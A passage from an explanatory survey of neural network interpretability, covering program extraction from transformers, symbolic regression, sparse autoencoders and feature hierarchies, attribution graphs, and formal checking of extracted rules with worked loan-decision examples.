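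3. Turn the scores into a prediction, with the highest score winning.

In "banana", "a" makes up 3/6 of the characters, "n" 2/6 and "b" 1/6, so the program predicts "a". A one-layer transformer whose first translation had 56 lines led to the same three-line program, as did all ten networks that Huang and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying without repeats, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and the method recovered a program. On the other three tasks, no network did, and the method recovered no program. For 14 of 17 formal languages, at least one network worked on longer strings, and the method recovered programs for nine of those 14. The method did not always need a network that worked reliably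 on long inputs. On one task, which interleaves three majority votes, it recovered programs from two of ten networks, although none of the ten worked reliably on such inputs.

Parity was among the failures. The best transformer was right 93.9% of the time at the training lengths but only 63.2% at lengths from 101 to 150, where guessing would give about 50%. Averaging is probably part of the reason, because one more yes among 150 answers hardly changes the average but should reverse the decision. On the fifth Tomita language, the best transformer's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 21.6% on long strings, although Weiss and colleagues had recovered this language from a recurrent network almost instantly. A particular network can therefore fail to learn a task that has a very short description.

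The number of lines also understates how much there is to read. The sorting program contains an operation that the method couldn't replace with a standard one. Huang and colleagues inspected twelve sample inputs and concluded that the operation turns a spread-out average into a single choice, but twelve examples can't establish this for every input.

Once readers understand the language's operations, especially averaging, they can check how a program should behave on inputs longer than any in the tests. One recovered program recognises brackets nested up to four deep by comparing the shares of opening and closing brackets. In a string of 150 symbols, these shares differ by 0.020 when three brackets are open and by 0.027 when four are open. The gap between those two values shrinks as the string grows, so a reader can see that rounding will eventually cause mistakes.

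*Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs, but from a "Discrete Transformer" designed for the purpose. Huang and colleagues work with ordinary transformers of at most four layers, each trained on a single task. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program.

### Searching for an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It usually works like evolution, combining and altering formulas and keeping the better ones. The search becomes impractical with many inputs because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially.

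In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) reduce the search by first training a network with separable parts to predict how particles accelerate. One part computes a "message" for each pair of particles, the network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. Forces between pairs add up the same way in Newtonian physics, so each part may have a simple formula.

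The program then fits a formula to each part separately. If each of the two parts has a billion candidate formulas, this means considering two billion formulas instead of the 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations in a joint search. Afterwards, Cranmer and colleagues replace the network's parts with the formulas and readjust the constants.

A longer formula can almost always fit a little better, so the program needs a way to decide when to stop. For each formula, it computes

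score = −(change in log error) / (change in complexity)

compared with the next simpler candidate. Complexity depends on how many operators, constants and variables the formula contains, and of which types. The following numbers are invented.

| Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The third formula is the best choice because increasing the complexity from 5 to 9 cuts the error by 95%, while the last six units of complexity barely reduce it.

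For particles attracted by a 1/*r*² force in three dimensions, the method found this formula for the main component of the message:

*m*₂ (0.021 Δ*x* − 0.077 Δ*y*) / *r*³

Here *m*₂ is the mass of one particle, *r* is the distance between the two, and Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the differences in their positions. Doubling all the distances doubles the top and multiplies the bottom by eight, so the force falls to a quarter, as it should. The formula can mix Δ*x* and Δ*y* because a network can mix the components of a force in its messages and separate them in the next part.

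The result depended on keeping the messages small. In networks with 100 numbers per message and no pressure to use fewer, the messages had almost no relation to the true forces. Limiting each message to as many numbers as there are dimensions made the match nearly perfect. A penalty on large messages worked equally well for most forces but failed for charged particles, where the messages accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the true forces.

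Cranmer and colleagues then tried to predict how much extra matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby, a problem without a known answer. Using a simulation with 215,854 clumps, they found a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. To test it on unfamiliar cases, they repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of clumps.

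| | Error on training clumps | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is more accurate than the network for dense clumps, but it doesn't describe how the network makes its predictions there. The difference between their errors implies that their predictions for these clumps differ by at least 0.05 on average.

To read an equation, people need to know algebra and what each variable measures, but they can then check its units, its symmetry and what happens at extremes. In the dark matter formula, distant clumps count for less, as physics suggests. The formula also adds a constant to each neighbour's mass, so unless that constant is zero, even a neighbour with almost no mass has some influence, which a physicist could question.

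### Equations in 2026

*SymTorch* (2026) applies symbolic regression to components of several kinds of network. It recovers forces between bodies and exact solutions of physical equations, including their constants. Its formulas for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, predict better than the network they came from. It also replaces one to seven layers' worth of components in language models with formulas, which makes the models 2% to 19% faster but not necessarily easier for people to read.

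*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) uses networks to choose the structure of an equation. A network's accuracy shows how accurate an equation with the same structure could be, so researchers can discard poor structures before searching for formulas. The paper also reports that giving the network many variables didn't work, and neither did fitting equations only to its most confident predictions. The researchers also couldn't find an equation for when the network would be confident, which would have helped readers judge when to trust the formula.

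Weighing an equation's error against its length is difficult because length depends on notation, as it does for rules. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) notes that there is no settled way to measure the length of an equation represented as a network during training. It therefore reports the whole family of candidate equations and offers its ranking only as a guide. A materials scientist can then choose a slightly less accurate equation whose terms make physical sense.

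## Which readable structures can be drawn from large language models?

With a whole language model, researchers usually look for features in the activations rather than for a short program. Many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually train a second network to find the features. They then name the features and arrange the names into a tree, a graph or an explanation of one output.

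### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called its dictionary. Let *x* be the activations of one layer at one token, which is a word or part of a word. The encoder calculates how active each feature is,

*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *c*),

and the decoder uses these values to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*.

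*E* and *D* are weight matrices, and *c* and *b* are constants. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training sets all of these numbers by minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which grows with the features' total activation and so keeps most features at zero. Without it, an SAE could rebuild *x* perfectly using two features per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values, but these features would be no easier to read than the neurons. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the sparsity term and instead keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

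In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. With about 40 to 50 active features per token, the SAEs accounted for 66% to 68% of the variation in the layer's activations.

The formula does not reward a feature for matching a human concept. Sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

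### How a feature gets its label

In practice, people interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and finding what they have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that people are interpreting a set of examples rather than a direction. In the terms used earlier, the feature supplies an extension, and the label is a guess at its intension.

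A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. To score a label, a language model reads it and new passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. On this kind of test, Shen and colleagues report 80.0% for an ordinary SAE and 86.4% for their own design. These scores need a baseline because if only four of fourteen passages activate the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

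Labels based on a feature's strongest activations can also miss what the feature does when it activates weakly. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", but also responds weakly to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which a reader would not expect from the label "time".

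### Splitting and absorption

A labelled feature is a candidate symbol, and the size of the dictionary affects its granularity. A small dictionary might have one feature for all punctuation marks. In a larger one, Martin-Linares and Ling explain, feature splitting may replace this feature with separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. The narrow features are readable, but the model may have been using the missing broad category.

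In feature absorption, the general feature remains but does not activate where a more specific one is active. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not respond to "short" because another feature responds to that word instead. The table shows what could happen with punctuation.

| Token | Both levels kept | After splitting | After absorption |
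|---|---|---|---|
| comma | punctuation, comma | comma | comma |
| full stop | punctuation | full stop | punctuation |
| question mark | punctuation | question mark | punctuation |

Absorption is harder to notice, because the label "punctuation" still fits nearly all the examples a person would look at, even though the accurate label would now be "punctuation except commas".

Jin and colleagues show that the usual training objectives favour both problems. Suppose a comma's activations consist of 4 units in a "punctuation" direction and 3 units in a "comma" direction at right angles to it. Two separate features would have a total activation of 4 + 3 = 7. A single feature pointing along the combined direction has an activation of only √(4² + 3²) = 5 and reconstructs the activations equally well. The single feature lowers the sparsity penalty, and in a TopK SAE it frees a place for another feature.

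Their remedy compares activations across many tokens. For pairs of features with similar directions, it penalises the length of each feature's list of activations. Suppose ten punctuation marks each have 4 units of "punctuation", and one of them is a comma that also has 3 units of "comma". If the "punctuation" feature is active on all ten, the two lengths are √160 and 3, which add up to about 15.6. If the comma feature absorbs "punctuation" on the comma, the lengths are 12 and 5, which add up to 17, so absorption now gives the larger penalty.

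The remedy can fail if the specific case is very common. With nine commas and one other mark, absorption would again give the lower total, 19 against 21.6. Jin and colleagues derive a condition under which the penalty discourages absorption, and that condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together. The smallest group of features has to rebuild the activations on its own, and so does each larger group that contains it. An early "punctuation" feature therefore has to cover commas too, because the smallest dictionary has no later feature to cover them. On a standard absorption test, Shen and colleagues report a score of 12.7 for a Matryoshka SAE and 51.4 for an ordinary one, where lower is better.

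### When a shared direction becomes cheaper

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE should represent a family of concepts by a single shared direction. Suppose the family is fruit. Each fruit's direction is

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = *v* + *a r*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *v* is the direction all fruits share, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is what distinguishes fruit *i*, and *a* is the size of that difference. If *k* fruits are active together, the activations are

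*x* = *kv* + *a* Σ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The sparsity penalty here is λ for each active feature, however strongly it is active. With a separate feature for every fruit, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λ*k*. With only the shared "fruit" feature, the penalty is λ, but the reconstruction misses all the differences, which adds an error of *a*²*k*. The shared feature is cheaper when λ + *a*²*k* < λ*k*, which means

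λ > *a*²*k* / (*k* − 1).

For three active fruits and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. It is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.28 for ten, so the shared feature more easily becomes the better choice when more members of the family appear together. With only one active fruit, a separate feature is always better. This limits the result, since a single token usually refers to at most one fruit.

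The derivation assumes that all the differences have the same size and are at right angles to each other and to *v*. It also compares only the two pure strategies. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues show that combining the shared feature with features for some of the differences never beats both, but using only two of the three fruit features, each at 13/9 of its normal strength, can. At the threshold of 0.375, this strategy has a loss of about 1.111, compared with 1.125 for each pure strategy. It has a lower loss than both for penalties between about 0.361 and 0.389, so the formula gives only the approximate penalty at which the best representation changes.

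The paper calls the collapse of specific features into a shared one "absorption". This is nearly the reverse of the punctuation example, where a specific feature leaves a gap in a general one. A design that reduces one problem can worsen the other. If a Matryoshka SAE's smallest dictionary fixes the shared direction *v*, adding a feature for one fruit is worthwhile only when the penalty λ is below *a*², which is 0.25 in the example. At a penalty of 0.3, an ordinary SAE would keep a separate feature for each of the three fruits, while the Matryoshka SAE would keep only "fruit".

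In simulations, the change happened within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. That check calculated the losses of the same two strategies, so it mainly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on simulated data are a better test, and they changed close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a real language model is more indirect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues studied families of nouns in Pythia-160m, a small open model. They took the families from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, and measured how much better an SAE's directions matched a family's shared direction than its individual members. This gap should be smaller for families with a higher predicted threshold. In held-out families, the correlation between the predicted threshold and the gap was −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce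 these correlations.

However, they had preregistered a different test, which failed. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the observed correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed the new measures, a different one for each layer, and fixed them before looking at the held-back families. The result is promising but covers only one model, whose SAEs use TopK rather than the penalty in the theory.

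### Trees, graphs and lattices of features

If a dictionary contains features for both "punctuation" and "comma", a reader would like to know that the first is more general. Cao and colleagues show that checking whether the general feature is active whenever the specific one is isn't enough to establish this. One feature they studied had no recognisable meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so it passed as the parent of many unrelated features. Weak activations of the "time" feature likewise made a feature for political words look like its child.

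The Tree SAE gives each feature at most one parent and sets the feature's activation to zero whenever the parent is inactive. Each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, also has to reconstruct the model's activations, which pushes a parent's direction to contribute to what its children represent. Because the design guarantees that a child is active only when its parent is, this pattern can't count as a discovery about the model.

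A tree is also too restrictive if a concept belongs under two headings. Shen and colleagues allow any number of parents. Their program compares complete sets of parents, including the empty set, and keeps a set only if

- the parents are active together in most cases where the child is;
- together they match the child's contribution better than competing sets do;
- the child adds something to the reconstruction that the parents don't.

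The resulting graph then guides further training of the SAE, and the program repeats the search on the new features.

One feature in the Gemma graph responds to "appellant" in discussions of lawsuits. Its three parents respond to phrases about appeals, to forms of the word "appeal", and to the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active at 442 of the 484 positions where the child feature was active, and the child was active at 442 of the 448 positions where all three parents were. One can therefore read the relation almost as a rule with three conditions, although each parent alone predicts the child poorly.

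Most features had no such relations. Of the 30,718 active features, 64.8% had neither parents nor children, 12.1% had only children, 17.7% had one parent and 5.4% had several parents.

Shen and colleagues tested samples of the relations by checking whether each relation held on new data, whether the child added something beyond its parents, and whether a language model given only the labels rated the relation as sensible. HSAE is another design that builds a tree during training.

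| Method | One-parent relations judged sensible | All sampled relations passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Graph learned with the SAE | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| HSAE | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 23.3% | 18.8% |

The tests behind the last column favour the new method, because two of the three closely resemble the rules it uses to select parents. The test of whether a relation makes sense is more independent, and on it the method's lead over an ordinary SAE shrinks to about 8 points for relations with one parent and 17 for relations with several. The judge was also a language model rather than a person. Cao and colleagues report that the Tree SAE finds more coherent pairs than earlier designs, but it comes last here, so the ranking depends on the test.

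Zhang, Lin and colleagues build a lattice by applying formal concept analysis, with inputs as cases and features as attributes. This needs no special training. In their example, pictures of tigers activate features 1, 2 and 4. Feature 4 also responds to cars, so it is a poor symbol for "tiger" on its own. The combination of all three features may be a good one.

The lattice also shows which distinctions the dictionary can't express. If every feature that is active for all commas is also active for all semicolons, no combination of features can pick out the commas alone.

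A larger dictionary doesn't always solve this. In an SAE with the encoder formula above, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so any combination of these features covers a region without holes or dents. If the activations for commas lay in the middle of those for other punctuation marks, no combination could cover all the other marks and leave out the commas. Even when a separation is possible, training may fail to find it.

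### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

If a hierarchy depended only on the model, different SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same one. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six SAE designs on activations from image models. For most designs, they built the hierarchy after training, from how often one feature was active when another was. The table shows five designs trained on activations from CLIP, which learned from images and their captions.

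| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE, fixed two-level hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

The five designs produced very different results from the same activations. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, so similar features are rarely active together and no hierarchy appears. H-SAE has the largest hierarchy because its design fixes the structure in advance, but its child features were often no more specific than their parents or had no clear meaning.

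The overall pattern was similar for two other image models. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how researchers train SAEs, provided the activations contain enough information. They also found a milder form of absorption, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one grows stronger.

Still, the model contributes to the structure. One hierarchy from CLIP grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a single concept. These look quite different, but English uses the word "pool" for all three, and CLIP learned from captions. The SAE's training objective alone would not easily explain this group.

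Artificial data with a known hierarchy can show whether an SAE misses structure. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates such data from trees of features in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Shen and colleagues adapted this procedure to create 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. Their own method recovered every set of parents. The Tree SAE and HSAE each found only two of the eight single parents, even though HSAE reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right hierarchy, and for a real language model there is no known hierarchy to compare with.

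The features also vary between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a stable core by training a sparse autoencoder, keeping the features that mattered most for predicting the next token, and starting the next round with those features' encoder directions. After seven rounds with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, 197 had been selected in both of the last two rounds. Because each round reused the encoder directions of selected features, this shows that the 197 features stayed useful, but not that training from scratch would find them again.

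### Attribution graphs

Hierarchies describe how features relate in general, while an attribution graph describes how they combined to produce one particular output. If a model completes "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the" with "yen", the graph might link a "Kyoto" feature to a "Japan" feature, which combines with a "currency" feature to produce "yen".

Each link has a number. If feature *s* has activation *f*<sub>*s*</sub> and the weight from *s* to *t* is *w*<sub>*st*</sub>, then *s* contributes

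*f*<sub>*s*</sub> × *w*<sub>*st*</sub>

to the input of *t*. If "Kyoto" has an activation of 4 and its weight to "Japan" is 0.5 (these numbers are invented), it contributes 2 units. A negative number means that one feature suppresses another. The researchers then remove weak links and merge features with similar meanings until the graph is small enough to read.

To make the contributions add up in this way, they usually replace parts of the model with a variant of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. They also fix the attention weights at their values for this prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Kyoto". Anything the features fail to reconstruct appears as an unlabeled error node.

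According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used this kind of analysis to trace multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and multilingual processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers one prompt, so a general claim about the model requires many graphs or further experiments.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

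Researchers label SAE features after finding them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start with the labels, which are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. For each token, they find the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic presented the work in *A global workspace in language models* on 6 July 2026.

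To find these directions, they ask how a tiny change to a layer's activations *h* would change the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average the answer over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*.

Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates the typical effect of *h* on the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. Averaging shows what the activations generally dispose the model to say, rather than their effect in one context.

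In one test, the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At one position midway through the copied sentence, the list contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output.

They also changed these directions. When the model was about to name soccer as the sport it was thinking of, swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one made it answer "rugby". Across many such tests, 88% of swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers.

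That success could follow from choosing directions for their effect on words. To test this, the researchers extracted a separate representation of each concept from the model's activations when the model was asked to talk about it. They split this representation into a part made up of a few word directions and a remainder, and gave both the same strength. Swapping the word-direction part worked 59% of the time and swapping the remainder worked 5% of the time, although the word-direction part held only 6% to 7% of the variation in the original representation.

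Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of representations to a "global workspace", a concept from a neuroscience theory about which information people can report and reason with. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss those that need several. In about the first third of the layers, the word lists are mostly noise.

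### How much of the model is in these structures?

An SAE that accounts for 67% of the variation in a layer leaves out a third of it, and that third could matter a great deal, because a small share of the variation can have a large effect. At most about 25 of Gurnee and colleagues' word directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation, yet they strongly affect what the model reports.

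Martin-Linares and Ling cite results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests, in which simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations often matched or beat sparse autoencoder (SAE) features when labelled examples were available. Larger SAE dictionaries rebuilt the activations better, but their results on practical tasks often stopped improving or got worse. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

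Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readable part. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage set in the past. When they asked it to predict the next word, it continued correctly in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the word lists. The model also used the tense when they asked when the events took place, and this time "past" appeared in the lists while it was reading the passage.

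## How can one tell whether the readable form describes the model?

Many of the readable forms described so far came with a fidelity score, but a high score does not always mean a good description. Suppose an auditor's rule for the loan neuron is to approve only applicants with both a steady income and savings. The neuron also approves applicants with a clean record and just one of the two. The rule is wrong about two of the eight kinds of applicant, so its fidelity is 75% if all eight are equally common.

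Now suppose the auditor tests the rule at a lender that specialises in people with past defaults, where only 5% of applicants have a clean record. Income and savings are each "yes" half the time, independently of everything else. The rule fails only for applicants with a clean record and exactly one of income and savings. They make up 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of applicants, so fidelity is now 97.5%, although neither the rule nor the neuron has changed. If the lender later attracts ordinary customers, so that 95% of applicants have a clean record, fidelity falls to 52.5%.

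Among applicants with a clean record, the rule agrees with the neuron half the time in all of these populations, no better than chance. Reporting fidelity separately for this group would reveal the problem, but the auditor would first have to think of splitting applicants by past defaults.

Some trained models have given similar results. NeuroRule's rules disagreed with their network on extreme breast cancer cases, and Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula disagreed with its network on the densest clumps. However, the published errors establish only the minimum disagreement, so we can't tell from them how closely each form matched its network on familiar cases. Stan and colleagues list "surrogate drift" among the typical pitfalls of symbolic explanations, and they found that evaluation practices differ widely between studies.

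### Checking a rule on every input

Formal checking avoids the choice of a sample by asking whether a rule is true for every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ ⇒ ψ, where φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the output. The rule holds for a network *N* if

φ(*x*) ⇒ ψ(*N*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

A single counterexample, however rare, refutes a rule that is meant to hold for every input. The auditor proposes two such rules. The first, "If income and savings, approve", holds for the loan neuron. The second, "Otherwise, refuse", fails because the neuron approves an applicant with an income, a clean record and no savings.

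Wurm defines two further properties for sets of rules:

- a set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules at once;
- a set is exhaustive if, for every input, the rules allow at most one output.

The three conjunctions for the loan neuron are consistent but not exhaustive, because they don't cover applicants with fewer than two yes answers. Adding "if at most one of the three holds, refuse" makes the set exhaustive. Exhaustive rules can still contradict each other. For example, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" together permit no output for any applicant, but they are exhaustive because exhaustiveness only requires that the rules permit at most one output per applicant.

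Consistency and exhaustiveness concern only the rules. The auditor's two rules have both properties but describe a different neuron, so someone still has to check that each rule holds for the network.

A fuzzy rule such as "if savings are high, the score is high" needs translating before a program can check it, because it has no definite truth value. Wurm translates such rules into statements about direction, for example that raising savings never lowers the score. A program can check this by running two copies of the network, one for each of the two inputs being compared. But the translation drops the membership degrees, so the check can't show whether "high" begins at a sensible value.

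Wurm proves that, when inputs and outputs are real numbers, a finite set of if-then rules can be consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network's output is constant. Any other ReLU network has a small region where the output varies and each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. A second network can shift inputs slightly within this region and then process them as the first network does. It produces only outputs that the first network also produces there, so it obeys the same rules but computes a different function.

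This limit doesn't apply to the exact trees described earlier because their leaves contain formulas that use the input, which Wurm's conclusions are not allowed to do. It doesn't affect the loan table either, because the table has only eight possible inputs.

### Why checking can be slow

Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. When a rule fails, the proof lists which ReLU units are on for some counterexample, and on which side of each boundary in the rule its input and output fall. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear, so a program can confirm that such a counterexample exists by solving a system of linear inequalities. Finding the right pattern of units is hard because each additional unit can double the number of patterns.

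"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. To show this, Wurm turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and asks for yes/no values that make every clause true. Write clip(*z*) for the function that limits *z* to the range from 0 to 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. The network works in three steps:

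1. For each variable *x*, it computes clip(2*x* − 1) to stand for "*x*" and clip(1 − 2*x*) to stand for "not *x*".
2. For each clause, it adds the three values concerned and clips the sum.
3. If there are *q* clauses, it outputs max(0, sum of the clause values − (*q* − 1)).

The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1, so the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For example, with the two clauses "*a* or *b* or *c*" and "not *a* or not *b* or not *c*", the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0 gives both clauses the value 1. The output is then 2 − 1 = 1, so this input solves the puzzle and shows that the rule is false. A program that could check rules quickly for every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

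The proof uses networks built to contain a puzzle, so a bank can't use it to predict how long a check of its own trained network will take. For a single neuron, checking a conjunction is easy however many inputs there are. For example, we might check the rule "if income and savings, approve" against a neuron with weights 0.62, 0.55 and 0.71 and a threshold of 1. We set income and savings to yes, which contributes 1.17, and give every other input its least favourable value. Here that adds 0, so the sum stays above 1 and the rule holds. In a deeper network, the time a check takes depends largely on how many units can still switch on or off once the rule's condition is met, and a narrow condition may leave only a few.

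For networks with yes/no inputs, Wurm's proof works even with a simple network. It uses the puzzle as the rule's condition and adds a conclusion that is never true, so the rule holds only if no input satisfies the condition. A short condition such as "income and savings" doesn't cause this particular difficulty.

Checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent or exhaustive is also at least this hard. Wurm doesn't show that these problems are in co-NP, so they may be harder.

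### The smallest reasons for a decision

An applicant who was refused a loan usually cares about that decision rather than the whole rule set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) presents a theory of the reasons for individual decisions. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's answers that fixes the decision whatever the other answers are, and that would no longer do so if any answer were removed from it.

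If all three answers are yes, the approval has three sufficient reasons, one for each pair of answers. For an applicant with a steady income, a clean record and no savings, the only sufficient reason is the income together with the clean record. The decision tree shown earlier also tested savings on this applicant's path, but the sufficient reason leaves that test out.

A program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the answers and going through them one at a time, dropping each answer if the remaining ones still fix the decision. This requires checking a rule at every step. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard if we assume nothing about how the function is written. It is easy for a decision tree, because the program only has to look for a path that fits the remaining answers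 but ends in a different decision.

There can also be too many reasons. At the bank that asks eleven questions and requires six yes answers, someone who answers yes to everything has 462 sufficient reasons. Each is short, but the full list is too long to read comfortably.

An auditor can still use sufficient reasons to answer some questions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* applies them to bias, for example. Suppose the bank replaced the question about defaults with one about whether the applicant lives in a wealthy district. An applicant with an income and savings gets the loan wherever they live, so one of the sufficient reasons doesn't include the district. An applicant with an income and no savings gets it only in a wealthy district, so every sufficient reason includes it. Changing only the district would reverse the second decision but not the first.

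The definition covers all combinations of answers, including ones that never occur. If nobody in the bank's town has savings without also having a steady income, savings alone guarantee approval in practice, but the sufficient reasons would still include a second answer.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

If people want to ask many such questions about one network, a program can convert it once into a form that makes them easy to answer. Researchers call this knowledge compilation. One such form is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which resembles a decision tree but lets different paths share the same test. For the loan neuron it looks like this:

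- Test 1: Steady income? If yes, go to test 2. If no, go to test 3.
- Test 2: Savings? If yes, approve. If no, go to test 4.
- Test 3: Savings? If yes, go to test 4. If no, refuse.
- Test 4: Free of past defaults? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

This saves only one test compared with the tree. But at the bank with eleven questions, the tree has 923 tests and the diagram has only 36, one for each pair of yes and no counts that leaves the decision open.

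A program can use the diagram to calculate how often the neuron approves applicants without sampling any. At the lender for people with past defaults, test 4 leads to approval 5% of the time. Test 2 then leads to approval 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5% of the time and test 3 2.5% of the time, so the neuron approves 27.5% of applicants overall. The auditor's rule approves 25%, and the neuron approves all of these applicants too, so the two disagree on exactly 2.5%, as before.

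*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) compiles networks whose neurons give yes/no outputs. The method turns each neuron into a logic circuit, then connects the circuits as the neurons were connected. Each neuron's circuit is tractable, meaning that certain questions about it can be answered quickly, but the combined circuit may not be.

Many tractable circuits require that the parts feeding into an "and" share no inputs. "Income or savings" is true for 3/4 of the combinations, and so is "savings or no past default". Multiplying these gives 9/16, but both statements are true for 5/8 of the combinations, because both depend on savings. Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so the program has to reorganise the connected circuit. The 2020 paper compiles it into another tractable form, called an SDD, which supports explanation and verification.

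Compilation doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty. If it makes the questions easy to answer, the conversion itself must be slow for some networks, because otherwise the problems above would be easy. Whether a program can compile a network in practice therefore depends on the network's structure as well as its number of neurons.

Even a perfect compilation describes only the decisions, so the two versions of the loan neuron produce the same diagram despite their different weights. To find out how a network reaches its decisions, one has to examine or change what happens inside it.

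### Swapping a value inside the network

Causal abstraction tests a readable form by changing a network's internal values. It treats the readable form as an algorithm and checks whether the algorithm's internal values play the same causal role as something in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

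The exact Łukasiewicz formula for the loan decision can serve as a small network, with one neuron for each connective:

*E* = clip(income + savings)

*B* = clip(income + savings − 1)

*G* = clip(*E* + no past default − 1)

decision = clip(*G* + *B*)

Suppose two researchers disagree about what *E* stands for:

- The first thinks it means "income or savings", and that the network approves if *E* and a clean record are both present, or if income and savings are.
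- The second thinks it means "savings or a clean record", and that the network approves if *E* and income are both present, or if savings and a clean record are.

Both algorithms give the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so their fidelity is 100% and comparing outputs can't settle the matter.

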